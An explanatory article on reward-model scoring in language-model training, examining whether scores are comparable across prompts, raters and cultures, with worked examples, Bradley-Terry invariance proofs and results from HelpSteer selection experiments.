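# Are reward scores comparable across prompts, raters and cultures?

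## What a reward score is and what comparing two of them requires

A reward score is a number that a computer model gives a piece of text to indicate how good an answer it is to a particular request. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward scores to train those models, filter training data and choose among draft answers. The scoring model is separate from the language model. People rate or compare answers, and the scoring model learns from their judgments to predict what they would prefer.

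That process doesn't guarantee that a 7 always means the same thing. A 7 may be high praise from a strict rater and a complaint from a lenient one. Its meaning may also differ between two requests, two languages, or two countries where people fill in questionnaires differently. How much this matters depends on what someone does with the scores.

### From a human judgment to a trained model

A prompt is the input to a language model, and a response is the text the model produces in reply. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the responses of many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the person judging the responses preferred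 GPT-4's.

This kind of judgment is called a pairwise choice. The alternative is a rating, which is a category or number that the rater assigns to one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Ratings carry more information than choices, but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most commonly reduce a pair of ratings to a record of which response was rated higher.

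Liu and colleagues divide the usual process of training a model from judgments into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect pairwise choices and fit a reward model to them, typically a language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model from the first stage, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher reward scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

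Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scored response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out. The gap measures how predictable the choice is, which is not quite the same as how much better the winner is. For example, nearly everyone may prefer a response with a spelling mistake corrected, even if the improvement is trivial.

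An AI judge, which does similar work, is a language model that receives the material to judge and written instructions for judging it. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a recent shift towards such judges, which either compare two responses or score each one alone. Scoring alone is the more demanding task here, since *RealMath-Eval* (2026) identifies it as the format for applications that need calibrated absolute judgments, such as grading students' work.

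### A simple measurement equation

Ratings and reward scores are both attempts to measure something nobody can observe directly, the latent quality of a response. A simple model of the attempt is:

observed score = offset + scale factor × latent quality + noise

The offset is a constant added to every score from one source, and the scale factor is a positive constant that multiplies quality before the offset is added. For example, a Fahrenheit reading equals 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32, so 68°F and 20°C are the same temperature. We know these constants for thermometers but not for raters or reward models, where they may also change with the prompt, the rater, the language or the rater's group.

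Noise is chance variation, as when a rater gives the same response a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of noise but does not remove an offset. If translating a prompt lowers all its scores by half a point, collecting more scores will only give a more precise estimate of the lowered value.

If two scores share the same offset and scale factor, subtracting one from the other cancels the offset and leaves the scale factor times the difference in quality, plus noise. If the offsets differ, their difference stays in the result, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the gap is due to quality.

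The equation is a simplification. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a Google DeepMind study, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) list additive and scale-and-shift biases among the usual models of how raters differ, but warn that real miscalibration is often more complicated. No single scale factor can describe a rater who uses only the two ends of a scale. Ratings also come in whole categories, so a strict rater is perhaps better described as someone with a high threshold for awarding a 4. The height of that threshold is the rater's severity. Still, the equation's two constants can explain most of what can go wrong when people compare scores.

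### Order, differences and levels

Suppose Ruth and Omar each score three responses, A, B and C, whose latent quality is 1, 2 and 4. Both perceive quality perfectly and there is no noise, so any disagreement comes from the scales. In the weakest case only the order of each rater's scores can be trusted:

| Response | Latent quality | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
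| C | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Omar has an offset of 1 and a scale factor of 2. Within either column, a higher number means a better response, but this doesn't always hold across columns. Omar gives A a 3 and Ruth gives B only a 2, though B is better. Omar also puts C four points above B, while Ruth puts it two points above, because his scale factor doubles the gap and not because he feels more strongly about the choice.

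Ranks stay the same under any distortion of the scores that keeps better responses above worse ones, including distortions the linear equation cannot describe. This is the appeal of discarding scores and keeping only ranks. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote an earlier defence of the practice, that viewers "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences". But discarding the scores also removes all information about strength of preference.

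Comparability of differences holds when a one-point gap stands for the same amount of quality whoever gives the scores. The raters share a scale factor, and their offsets may differ:

| Response | Latent quality | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Ruth and Omar now agree that C beats B by two points, but 4 is Ruth's score for the best response and Omar's score for the worst. Some training methods assume, with little discussion, that score differences are comparable across raters. Meta trained the reward model for Llama 2 with a margin term, which pushes the model to separate two responses' scores more widely when raters expressed a stronger preference. In an example from Lambert's textbook, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Using the same formula for all raters assumes that a three-point gap means the same thing from each of them.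 Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk, which doesn't show whether the gaps were ever comparable.

Levels are comparable when the same score means the same quality, whoever gave it. Both constants are shared:

| Response | Latent quality | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Ruth scores one response and Omar scores another, we can conclude from their scores which response is better only if they both use the scale in the same way. The corresponding condition for groups of raters is measurement invariance, which means that responses of equal latent quality get the same distribution of ratings in every group. Psychologists have formal tests for this condition.

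Under the linear equation, comparable levels imply comparable differences, but this is not true in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, which covers the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision, treats comparisons of level and of unit as separate assumptions. For example, if all raters crowd good responses together near the top of the scale in the same way, equal scores still mean equal quality, but a one-point gap near the top represents a larger difference in quality than one near the bottom.

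Benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models, chiefly by checking whether each one scored the single correct response above three wrong responses to the same prompt. One of its six subject areas also tests the size of score differences. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a model does well if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A model could pass this test on every prompt even if its scores for different prompts had no common level.

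### Which decisions need which comparability

| Decision | Comparability needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response to one prompt | Order, within that prompt | All candidates share one offset and one scale factor |
| Applying one threshold to many prompts | Levels across prompts, at least at the threshold | A high offset lets bad responses through |
| Averaging over raters who all rated every response | Differences across raters | Each rater's offset moves every response equally |
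| Averaging over raters who rated different responses | Levels across raters | A response can win by drawing lenient raters |
| Maximizing a sum over people | Differences across people | Offsets cancel, but a scale factor acts as a hidden weight |
| Protecting the worst-off person | Levels across people | Someone must first identify who is worst off |

The difference between the top two rows is easy to underestimate because both use the same scores from the same reward model. Lambert's textbook gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each, from which a developer wants to keep five responses for further training. Taking the best response to each prompt keeps scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall drops the fifth prompt, whose best response scored 0.6, and keeps two responses to the third. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for the fifth prompt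 would not change the best response to each prompt, and no pairwise comparison within a prompt could reveal the change. But the overall top five would then include two responses to the fifth prompt and none to the first, so whether a prompt appears in the training data would depend on an arbitrary constant.

Using a threshold requires slightly less than full comparability of levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the parallel case of a poverty count, which ranks policies by how many people fall below zero. Zero must mean the same thing for everyone, but the numbers above and below it can be scaled differently for each person. Similarly, a filter that discards responses scoring below 0.7 only needs 0.7 to mark the same quality for every prompt.

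*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) contains a pair of policies that illustrate the last two rows. Policy *x* gives two people well-being of 40 and 70, and policy *y* gives them 50 and 50. The sum favors *x*, by 110 to 100, while a rule that protects the worst-off person favors *y*. Suppose the first person's numbers had come out 20 points higher because of a different offset. Then *x* would give 60 and 70, and *y* would give 70 and 50. The sum would still favor *x* by 10 points, but the worst-off rule would now favor *x* too. If the first person's original numbers had instead come out three times as large, *x* would give 120 and 70, and *y* would give 150 and 50. The sum would then favor *y*, and the worst-off rule would favor *x*. Unknown offsets therefore cannot change which policy has the larger sum, but unknown scale factors can, and either can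 change which policy the worst-off rule favors.

### Scale habits and values

So far Ruth and Omar have agreed about quality and differed only in how they turn it into numbers, but real raters also disagree about quality. Suppose both rate a joke about religion 2 out of 5. Ruth finds the joke harmless but rarely gives high marks. She would rate it 4 on a common scale, so her offset is −2. Omar uses the scale at face value and gives the joke a 2 because he finds it offensive. A developer should add 2 points to Ruth's rating but leave Omar's unchanged, because his low rating is the judgment he was asked to give. Correcting both ratings would erase Omar's objection, while correcting neither would record an objection that Ruth never had.

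Mishra and colleagues build the distinction into a model of safety ratings. Each item has a true severity, which is how harmful it is. One function turns true severity into the severity a particular rater perceives, and another turns perceived severity into the probability of each score. A rater's values and experience affect the first function, and their habits in using the scale affect the second. The model assumes that perceived severity rises with true severity for every rater, so it fits disagreements about how bad an insult is better than disagreements about which of two insults is worse.

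Disagreements about order are easier to diagnose than disagreements about level. Differences in scale use cannot reverse an order if each rater gives better responses higher scores, so if Ruth consistently prefers B to C and Omar prefers C to B, they differ in something other than how they use the scale. When their orders agree and only the levels differ, the cause could be scale use or something else. Morreau and Weymark give an exact example of this ambiguity. If everyone's well-being is halved and the unit of measurement is then halved too, the numbers return to 40 and 70 against 50 and 50, although everyone is worse off. They propose treating the scale, including an account of what each grade means, as part of the data.

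Raters who rank two responses in opposite orders may also share the same values. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters asked which response is more "helpful", which one takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. They may want the same things from an AI system and still choose differently, because they are answering different questions. The remedy in that case is to rewrite the question. The paper treats personalization as a possible remedy when values really differ, in line with pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values differ.

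Some ratings may express no view at all. In experiments on PRISM and a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters whose answers were least consistent. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These large effects show how much the results depend on which raters are kept. They don't show that the excluded raters had no opinions, because someone whose judgment properly depends on context can also look inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a rating means what it appears to mean, since a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will repeat the same ratings. Distinguishing a strict rater from a disapproving one requires an anchor, an item that means the same to both of them, and such items are likely to be scarcest on the subjects where people's values differ most.

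## Why training on pairwise choices leaves each prompt's score level free

Raters normally choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model treats each choice as evidence about the difference between the two responses' scores. Because raters don't compare responses to different prompts, something other than their choices must set the level of each prompt's scores.

### The invariance proof

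Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives response y to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a quantity called the loss:

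loss = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Now take any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every score difference within a prompt stays the same, and so do the predicted probabilities and the loss. This holds for any c, which could be 3 for one prompt and −500 for the next.

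Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 1 and 2, and two poems scores of 4 and 5. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time. When a rater does choose it, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. Swapping the levels, so that the tax answers get 4 and 5 and the poems get 1 and 2, would fit the raters' choices equally well.

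Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help, because raters would still compare only responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with the public arenas in which people compare the answers of competing language models. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Common opponents link any two of its models, so the only free constant is one added to all 130 scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general conditions for a unique solution. The comparisons must form a connected network, and someone must fix the remaining constant, for example by making the scores sum to zero. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, against another response to its own prompt. No chain of comparisons connects the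 tax question to the poems, so each prompt has its own free constant.

### What sets the level in practice

A trained reward model still outputs definite numbers, so each prompt's scores have some level. If the model were just a table with a separate entry for each response, each training step would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. The pair's average would never change, so each prompt's level would stay at its initial value, which is usually random.

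Real reward models compute scores from features that many prompts share. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) covers the simple case where a score is a weighted sum of features. The likelihood of a choice then depends only on the differences between the two responses' features. A feature that describes the prompt alone, such as "this is a request for code", is the same for both responses, so it cancels and the choices contain no information about its weight.

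The model learns weights from the choices for features that vary between responses, and those weights affect score levels on every prompt. Suppose raters like detail, and the model learns to add one point per unit of it. If all the answers to an essay prompt have about 6 units and all the answers to a factual question have about 2, the essays will score about 4 points higher, even though no rater compared an essay with a factual answer.

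Regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights or outputs small, also affects the level. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that, in neural networks generally, when many solutions fit the training data equally well, regularization and the path of optimization determine which one the network reaches. Developers can also choose the level deliberately. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which calls the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined", adds a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. Our scores of 1 and 2 would move towards −0.5 and 0.5, and so would 4 and 5.

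That penalty was meant to fix a problem with ensembles, in which several reward models score the same response and the developer takes, say, the lowest score as a cautious estimate. Suppose one model gives A and B scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 4. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, so B ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from both of the second model's scores leaves its training loss unchanged, but the lowest scores become −5 and −6, so A ranks higher. The penalty makes all the models set the level by the same convention. But that convention gives two excellent responses the same average score as two terrible ones, so the level doesn't show how good the responses are.

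A prompt's score level may still correlate with the quality of its responses, if the features that make one response better than another on the same prompt also make responses to some prompts better than responses to others. That seems plausible for factual accuracy and much less so for length, but the training data cannot confirm it in either case.

### What the size of a gap measures

Pairwise choices do constrain the scale factor, unlike the level, because doubling all the score gaps would change the model's predictions. But training fits the gaps to how consistently raters prefer one response, which can be misleading, as the earlier example of a corrected spelling mistake shows.

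Suppose 98% of raters prefer the version of an answer with its spelling corrected. The log-odds are log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. If raters split 60 to 40 between two answers to a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation, the log-odds are 0.4. A reward model that fits both splits perfectly scores the two spellings nearly ten times as far apart as the two pieces of medical advice.

As Sun and colleagues explain, this assumes that each response has a fixed utility, each rater adds a personal bias, and the rater picks whichever response has the higher total. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the difference between a rater's two biases has the same bell-shaped distribution, the standard logistic, for every prompt. If the biases are twice as spread out on some prompt, a utility difference of 2 produces a score gap of only 1. Sun and colleagues note that such constants can be absorbed into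 the utilities. Doing so keeps the predicted probabilities right, but if the spread varies from prompt to prompt, so does the unit of the scores.

When raters unanimously prefer one response, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, because no finite gap gives a predicted probability of 100%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the training signal from a pair is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and about 0.02 at a gap of 4. The gap therefore widens more and more slowly, and its final size depends partly on when training stops. Raters also usually judge each pair only once, so the data don't directly show a 60-40 split, and the model has to estimate it from choices between similar pairs.

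Fitted scores can even put responses in the wrong order when raters don't notice everything that matters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* constructs a case in which the scores rank response B above response A, although A is better on careful deliberation.

### Ratings do pin the level

A developer who has ratings can instead train the reward model to reproduce them, by minimizing the average squared error between score and rating. This is regression. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split that loss for each prompt into two parts:

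average squared error = variance of the errors within the prompt + (mean score − mean rating)²

The first part measures whether the scores have the right gaps, and the second whether they have the right level. Here are three sets of scores for two responses that raters gave a 4 and a 5:

| Scores | Errors | Within-prompt term | Prompt-mean term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −3 and −3 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 and 4 | +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
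| 4 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for the first row and the third. Regression penalizes the first row heavily, and adding 3 to both scores removes the penalty. But regression fixes the level only if it uses the ratings themselves. If the developer trains only on the difference between two ratings, the prompt-mean term disappears and the level is free again.

Regression ties scores to ratings, which are not the same as quality. If one strict rater judges every response to a prompt, that rater's severity becomes the prompt's offset.

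Other training methods can also fix a level without giving it the meaning a developer wants. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single prompt and response, whether the response won its comparison. Adding a constant to both scores changes this loss, which fixes the level. But every comparison between two responses to the same prompt produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate is 50% for every prompt, however good or bad its responses are.

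*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to set score levels with less labeling work than full ratings require. It argues that Bradley-Terry scores make it hard to set a threshold for acceptable responses. Its reward model predicts a probability for each point on a rating scale, and some of the training pairs also have labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which push the probability into the matching part of the scale. Adding the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one point at each of four model sizes, but that accuracy measures how often the model picks the better of two responses, which doesn't test levels.

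### Letting raters compare responses to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require the two responses to answer the same prompt. In 2024 Sun and colleagues proposed asking raters whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. The constants c(x₁) and c(x₂) then no longer cancel. In the earlier example, the model would predict that the poem with a score of 4 beats the tax answer with a score of 2 in 88% of comparisons. If raters split evenly, the poem scores are 2 points too high relative to the tax scores. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant remains free for the whole dataset.

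Sun and colleagues were more interested in getting better data than in score levels. Their argument assumes that the utilities of responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and that raters make fewer mistakes when two utilities are further apart. Responses to different prompts differ not only by the spread within each prompt but also because some prompts get better responses on average, so the expected gap is at least as large as for same-prompt pairs and raters label more pairs correctly. In one of their numerical cases, raters get 67.5% of same-prompt pairs right. If average utility varies as much between prompts as utility does within them, the variance of the gap doubles for cross-prompt pairs and accuracy rises to 72.5%.

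They tested the idea with six language models and two datasets. They trained each reward model on 40,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better results than same-prompt ones. The advantage was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when they paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs looked much like the similar ones, which suggests the problem is common. Shen and colleagues later found that cross-prompt comparisons also made labeling more efficient when an algorithm chose which pairs to label.

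The two papers' reasoning is in tension. Larger gaps make labels more accurate, but Shen and colleagues point out that a model learns little from an obvious comparison, just as a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. So a higher share of correct labels isn't enough to show that the data are better.

The more serious limitation is that Sun and colleagues' 2024 experiments used existing reward models to simulate the raters instead of using people. A reward model scores every response on a single scale by construction, so it can always rank a poem against a tax answer. The proposal depends on the assumption that all prompts share one utility scale, and the simulation builds that assumption in. If the simulated rater had been trained on same-prompt pairs, its score level for each prompt would be arbitrary, and the new model would learn those arbitrary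 levels. Using the new model to pick the best response to each prompt wouldn't reveal the error.

Human raters comparing responses to different prompts would have to decide what makes one response better than another. A flawless answer to a trivial request might beat a decent attempt at a hard one if raters judge how well each response fulfills its request, but lose if they judge how valuable it is. If raters used different criteria, their comparisons would link the prompts without putting the scores on a common scale.

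### When the offset attaches to a format

In theory, an offset that depends only on the prompt is harmless when the policy is trained with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, because it cancels in the ideal solution given by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the offset a reward model learns can depend on the response's format, which they call prompt-template bias. A reward model processes the prompt and the response as one continuous text. If every training response to "write a tech article" is a tech article, the model can attach that prompt's free offset to the format instead of the request.

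The offset does no harm as long as responses keep to the requested format. But during training the policy tries other formats, and a tech article written in reply to a request for a poem may still receive the high offset for tech articles. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and a standard reward model scored a tech article higher (−3.01) than an actual advertisement (−3.15).

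Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score of a prompt's responses from the prompt alone. An extra term in the loss pulls the scores and this prediction together, and the developer subtracts the prediction from each score before training the policy. With the correction, the advertisement ranked first, at −4.19 against −5.76. The prediction is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it could not have reversed the order by itself. The extra loss term must have changed what the reward model learned.

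The results on Llama-2-7b, a small open model from 2023, are mixed. With the correction alone, the policy's score rose from 29.5 to 31.6 on a reading benchmark but fell from 3.09 to 2.98 on a conversation test. The reward model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 74.0% on ordinary chat and rose by about three points on safety and on reasoning. Combining the method with a correction for response length raised the conversation score to 3.67, compared with 3.12 for an existing length correction alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their added constraints can make the reward model less accurate.

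They also assume that different kinds of prompt should have similar average scores once the bias is gone. That is reasonable if the differences in level are arbitrary. But if some prompts really do get better responses, subtracting the average also removes that real difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a similar subtraction made reward models worse at selecting good responses from a mixed pool.

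## How well real reward models compare responses to different prompts

Pairwise training doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt, but the levels a reward model learns may still contain information about quality. One way to test this is to have the model choose from a pool of responses to different prompts and check how good its choices are.

### Selecting from a mixed pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built their Poolwise protocol around this test. A reward model scores every response in the pool, and the developer keeps the 30% with the highest scores, whichever prompts they answer. The result is the average human rating of those responses. The protocol separately reports within-prompt accuracy, or how often the model gives the higher score to the better of two responses to the same prompt.

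The main pool contains 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses that contractors rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A random 30% of the responses, or 454, would have an average rating of 2.83, and the 454 highest-rated would average 3.73. Selecting 30% with each of six open reward models, three trained on pairwise choices and three on ratings, gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33. That is roughly 40% to 55% of the possible improvement over random selection.

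Most of the shortfall comes from comparisons across prompts. If a developer kept the model's ranking within each prompt but used the ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, the average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add another 0.04 to 0.06 points. Both gains are probably overestimates, because only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and selecting by those ratings favors responses that were rated highly by chance.

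### Training a model on the right level

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss into a within-prompt term and a prompt-mean term, then trained three versions of the same model. The first learned each prompt's correct mean rating. For the second, they shuffled the means among the prompts, so a prompt with excellent responses might get the mean of one with poor responses. For the third, they dropped the prompt-mean term. All three versions learned from the correct rating gaps between responses to the same prompt.

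They trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, with five runs per version. They then tested the models on 1,123 other prompts, where random selection gives an average rating of 2.85:

| Mean rating used in training | Kept rating, 1.7 billion parameters | Within-prompt accuracy | Kept rating, 0.6 billion parameters | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
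| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The correct means improved selection by about 0.1 points over either alternative, and did so in every matched pair of runs. At both sizes, the version without a mean term had the highest within-prompt accuracy but kept worse responses than the version with correct means. The differences in accuracy are less than one percentage point, so they are little evidence that ranking well within prompts harms selection. But a developer who chose a filter by its score on a standard benchmark would have picked the version without a mean term.

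A second experiment compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a later dataset. In the larger model, regression with correct means kept responses that were rated 0.18 points higher than those Bradley-Terry kept. When each model only picked the best of four responses to one prompt, the regression model's lead was 0.016 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its advantage therefore came almost entirely from comparing responses to different prompts.

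### Subtracting each prompt's average score

If a prompt's score level were arbitrary, removing it should improve selection. Reference centering does this by generating a separate set of responses to the same prompt, scoring them with the same reward model, and subtracting their mean score from the score of each candidate. Here is a made-up example in which a developer keeps two of four responses:

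| Response | Human rating | Raw score | Mean score of references | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax answer 1 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Tax answer 2 | 3 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Poem 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Poem 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Selecting by raw score keeps both tax answers, which have an average rating of 3.5. Selecting by centered score keeps the first poem and the first tax answer, which have an average rating of 3. Centering preserves the order within each prompt but removes the information that the tax answers were better.

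Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve references per prompt with two small language models. Centering also lowered the average rating of the kept responses for all six real reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. For the model with the largest drop, it replaced half of the kept responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and the added ones 2.65, so the overall average fell by half that difference. For every model, centering removed responses to the prompts with the best-rated candidates and added responses to the prompts with the worst-rated ones.

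Raw scores therefore contain information about which prompts received good responses, even though the pairwise loss doesn't require it. The two models that lost the most from centering were trained on pairwise choices. A version of Qwen3 trained without a mean term also lost 0.16 points, although its training loss didn't depend on levels. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model can get useful levels from features it learned from differences between responses to the same prompt. The version trained on shuffled means lost only 0.07 points, as one would expect if its levels contained less useful information.

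The result holds for more than one kind of rating. On prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a required word count, centering lowered the share of kept responses that followed the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries scored by how much of the key content they included, centering reduced quality for five of the six models, though the drop was clear for only four. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse HelpSteer responses after centering, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

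The loss depends partly on the references. References from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, caused smaller losses than references from either of the first two. No set of references isolates the arbitrary part of a prompt's level, because the references' mean score also reflects how well the models that wrote them handle that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several compromises, including a formula with a fitted weight for the reference mean, but none clearly beat raw scores on new prompts.

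Raw reward scores are still unreliable as absolute standards. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, although the average human ratings in the two datasets differ by less than 0.1 points. The share of kept responses rated below 2 also rose, from at most 3% to between 3% and 9%. Different people rated the two datasets, so some of that rise may come from the raters.

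### How much of the variation lies between prompts

The between-prompt variance share is the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. A share of 1 means all responses to a prompt get the same score. At 0, responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, and an estimate can fall slightly below 0 if they are less alike.

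| Source of scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six open reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Model scores depend on the prompt much more than human ratings do. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the difference, because it adds variation among the ratings of responses to the same prompt. Correcting for this noise raises the prompt's share of the variation in human ratings on HelpSteer to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes the raters were. On HelpSteer2, the corrected share is still about zero.

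Some of what remains looks like the arbitrary offset that theory allows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 models they checked scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed between the halves. A filter using these scores would discard too many responses to long prompts.

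Other parts of the variation between prompts do track quality. On HelpSteer, the researchers compared a model's mean score for half of a prompt's responses with the mean human rating of the other half, so that no response affected both numbers. The correlations for the six models ranged from 0.22 to 0.31. Using human ratings for both halves gives 0.38, so the models predict a prompt's mean rating only somewhat less well than human ratings of its other responses do.

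This information seems to depend on how well a response fits its request. When a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaced every prompt, the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to the same question resemble each other. But the correlation between mean scores and mean ratings across all four responses, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. A high between-prompt share therefore doesn't show that a model compares responses to different prompts well.

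### Why the two sets of human ratings differ

The two datasets differ in who wrote the responses. In HelpSteer, a single language model with 43 billion parameters wrote all four responses to each prompt, so if it couldn't handle a request, all four were likely to be poor. In HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the two responses to each prompt always came from different sources, which included several language models and human writers. A poor response from one source was therefore weaker evidence that the other response was poor too.

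HelpSteer's raters judged each response independently. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had raters judge both responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. But someone who has just read an excellent answer may mark down a decent one that would have earned a 3 on its own. That would make rating differences within a prompt more informative but ratings less comparable across prompts.

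It's unclear from the evidence which explanation matters more. In HelpSteer2's training data, the helpfulness ratings of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of −0.08. Contrast between the responses could make the correlation slightly negative, and so could using different sources, since a response from the weakest source always appears with one from a stronger source. Having the same people rate both responses should raise the correlation, because a strict rater lowers both ratings.

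HelpSteer2's raters also judged how complex each response was. The between-prompt share for complexity is 0.64, about the same as in HelpSteer, so rating responses one after the other evidently doesn't remove every difference between prompts. For verbosity, however, the share falls from 0.46 in HelpSteer to zero in HelpSteer2. This pattern slightly favors the explanation based on sources, because two answers about quantum physics will both be complex whoever writes them, but their length depends on the writer.

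The prompts differ too. HelpSteer's prompts average about 2,500 characters and often include a document to summarize or search, while HelpSteer2's average about 700 and come mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski conclude that they cannot separate the effects of responses, raters and procedure. Having the same people rate the same responses both singly and in sequence would isolate the effect of procedure.

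The models' higher shares may be partly right if contrast between responses removed real differences in average quality between prompts from the HelpSteer2 ratings. But if the responses were equally good on average for every prompt, the models are adding differences that don't exist.

Mean ratings can still be useful for training when the share is near zero. A pair rated 4 and 3 has a higher mean than a pair rated 2 and 1, even if such pairs are no more common than chance would predict. This may be why training on correct means improved selection with HelpSteer2 pairs as well.

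### When agreement across prompts hides poor choices within them

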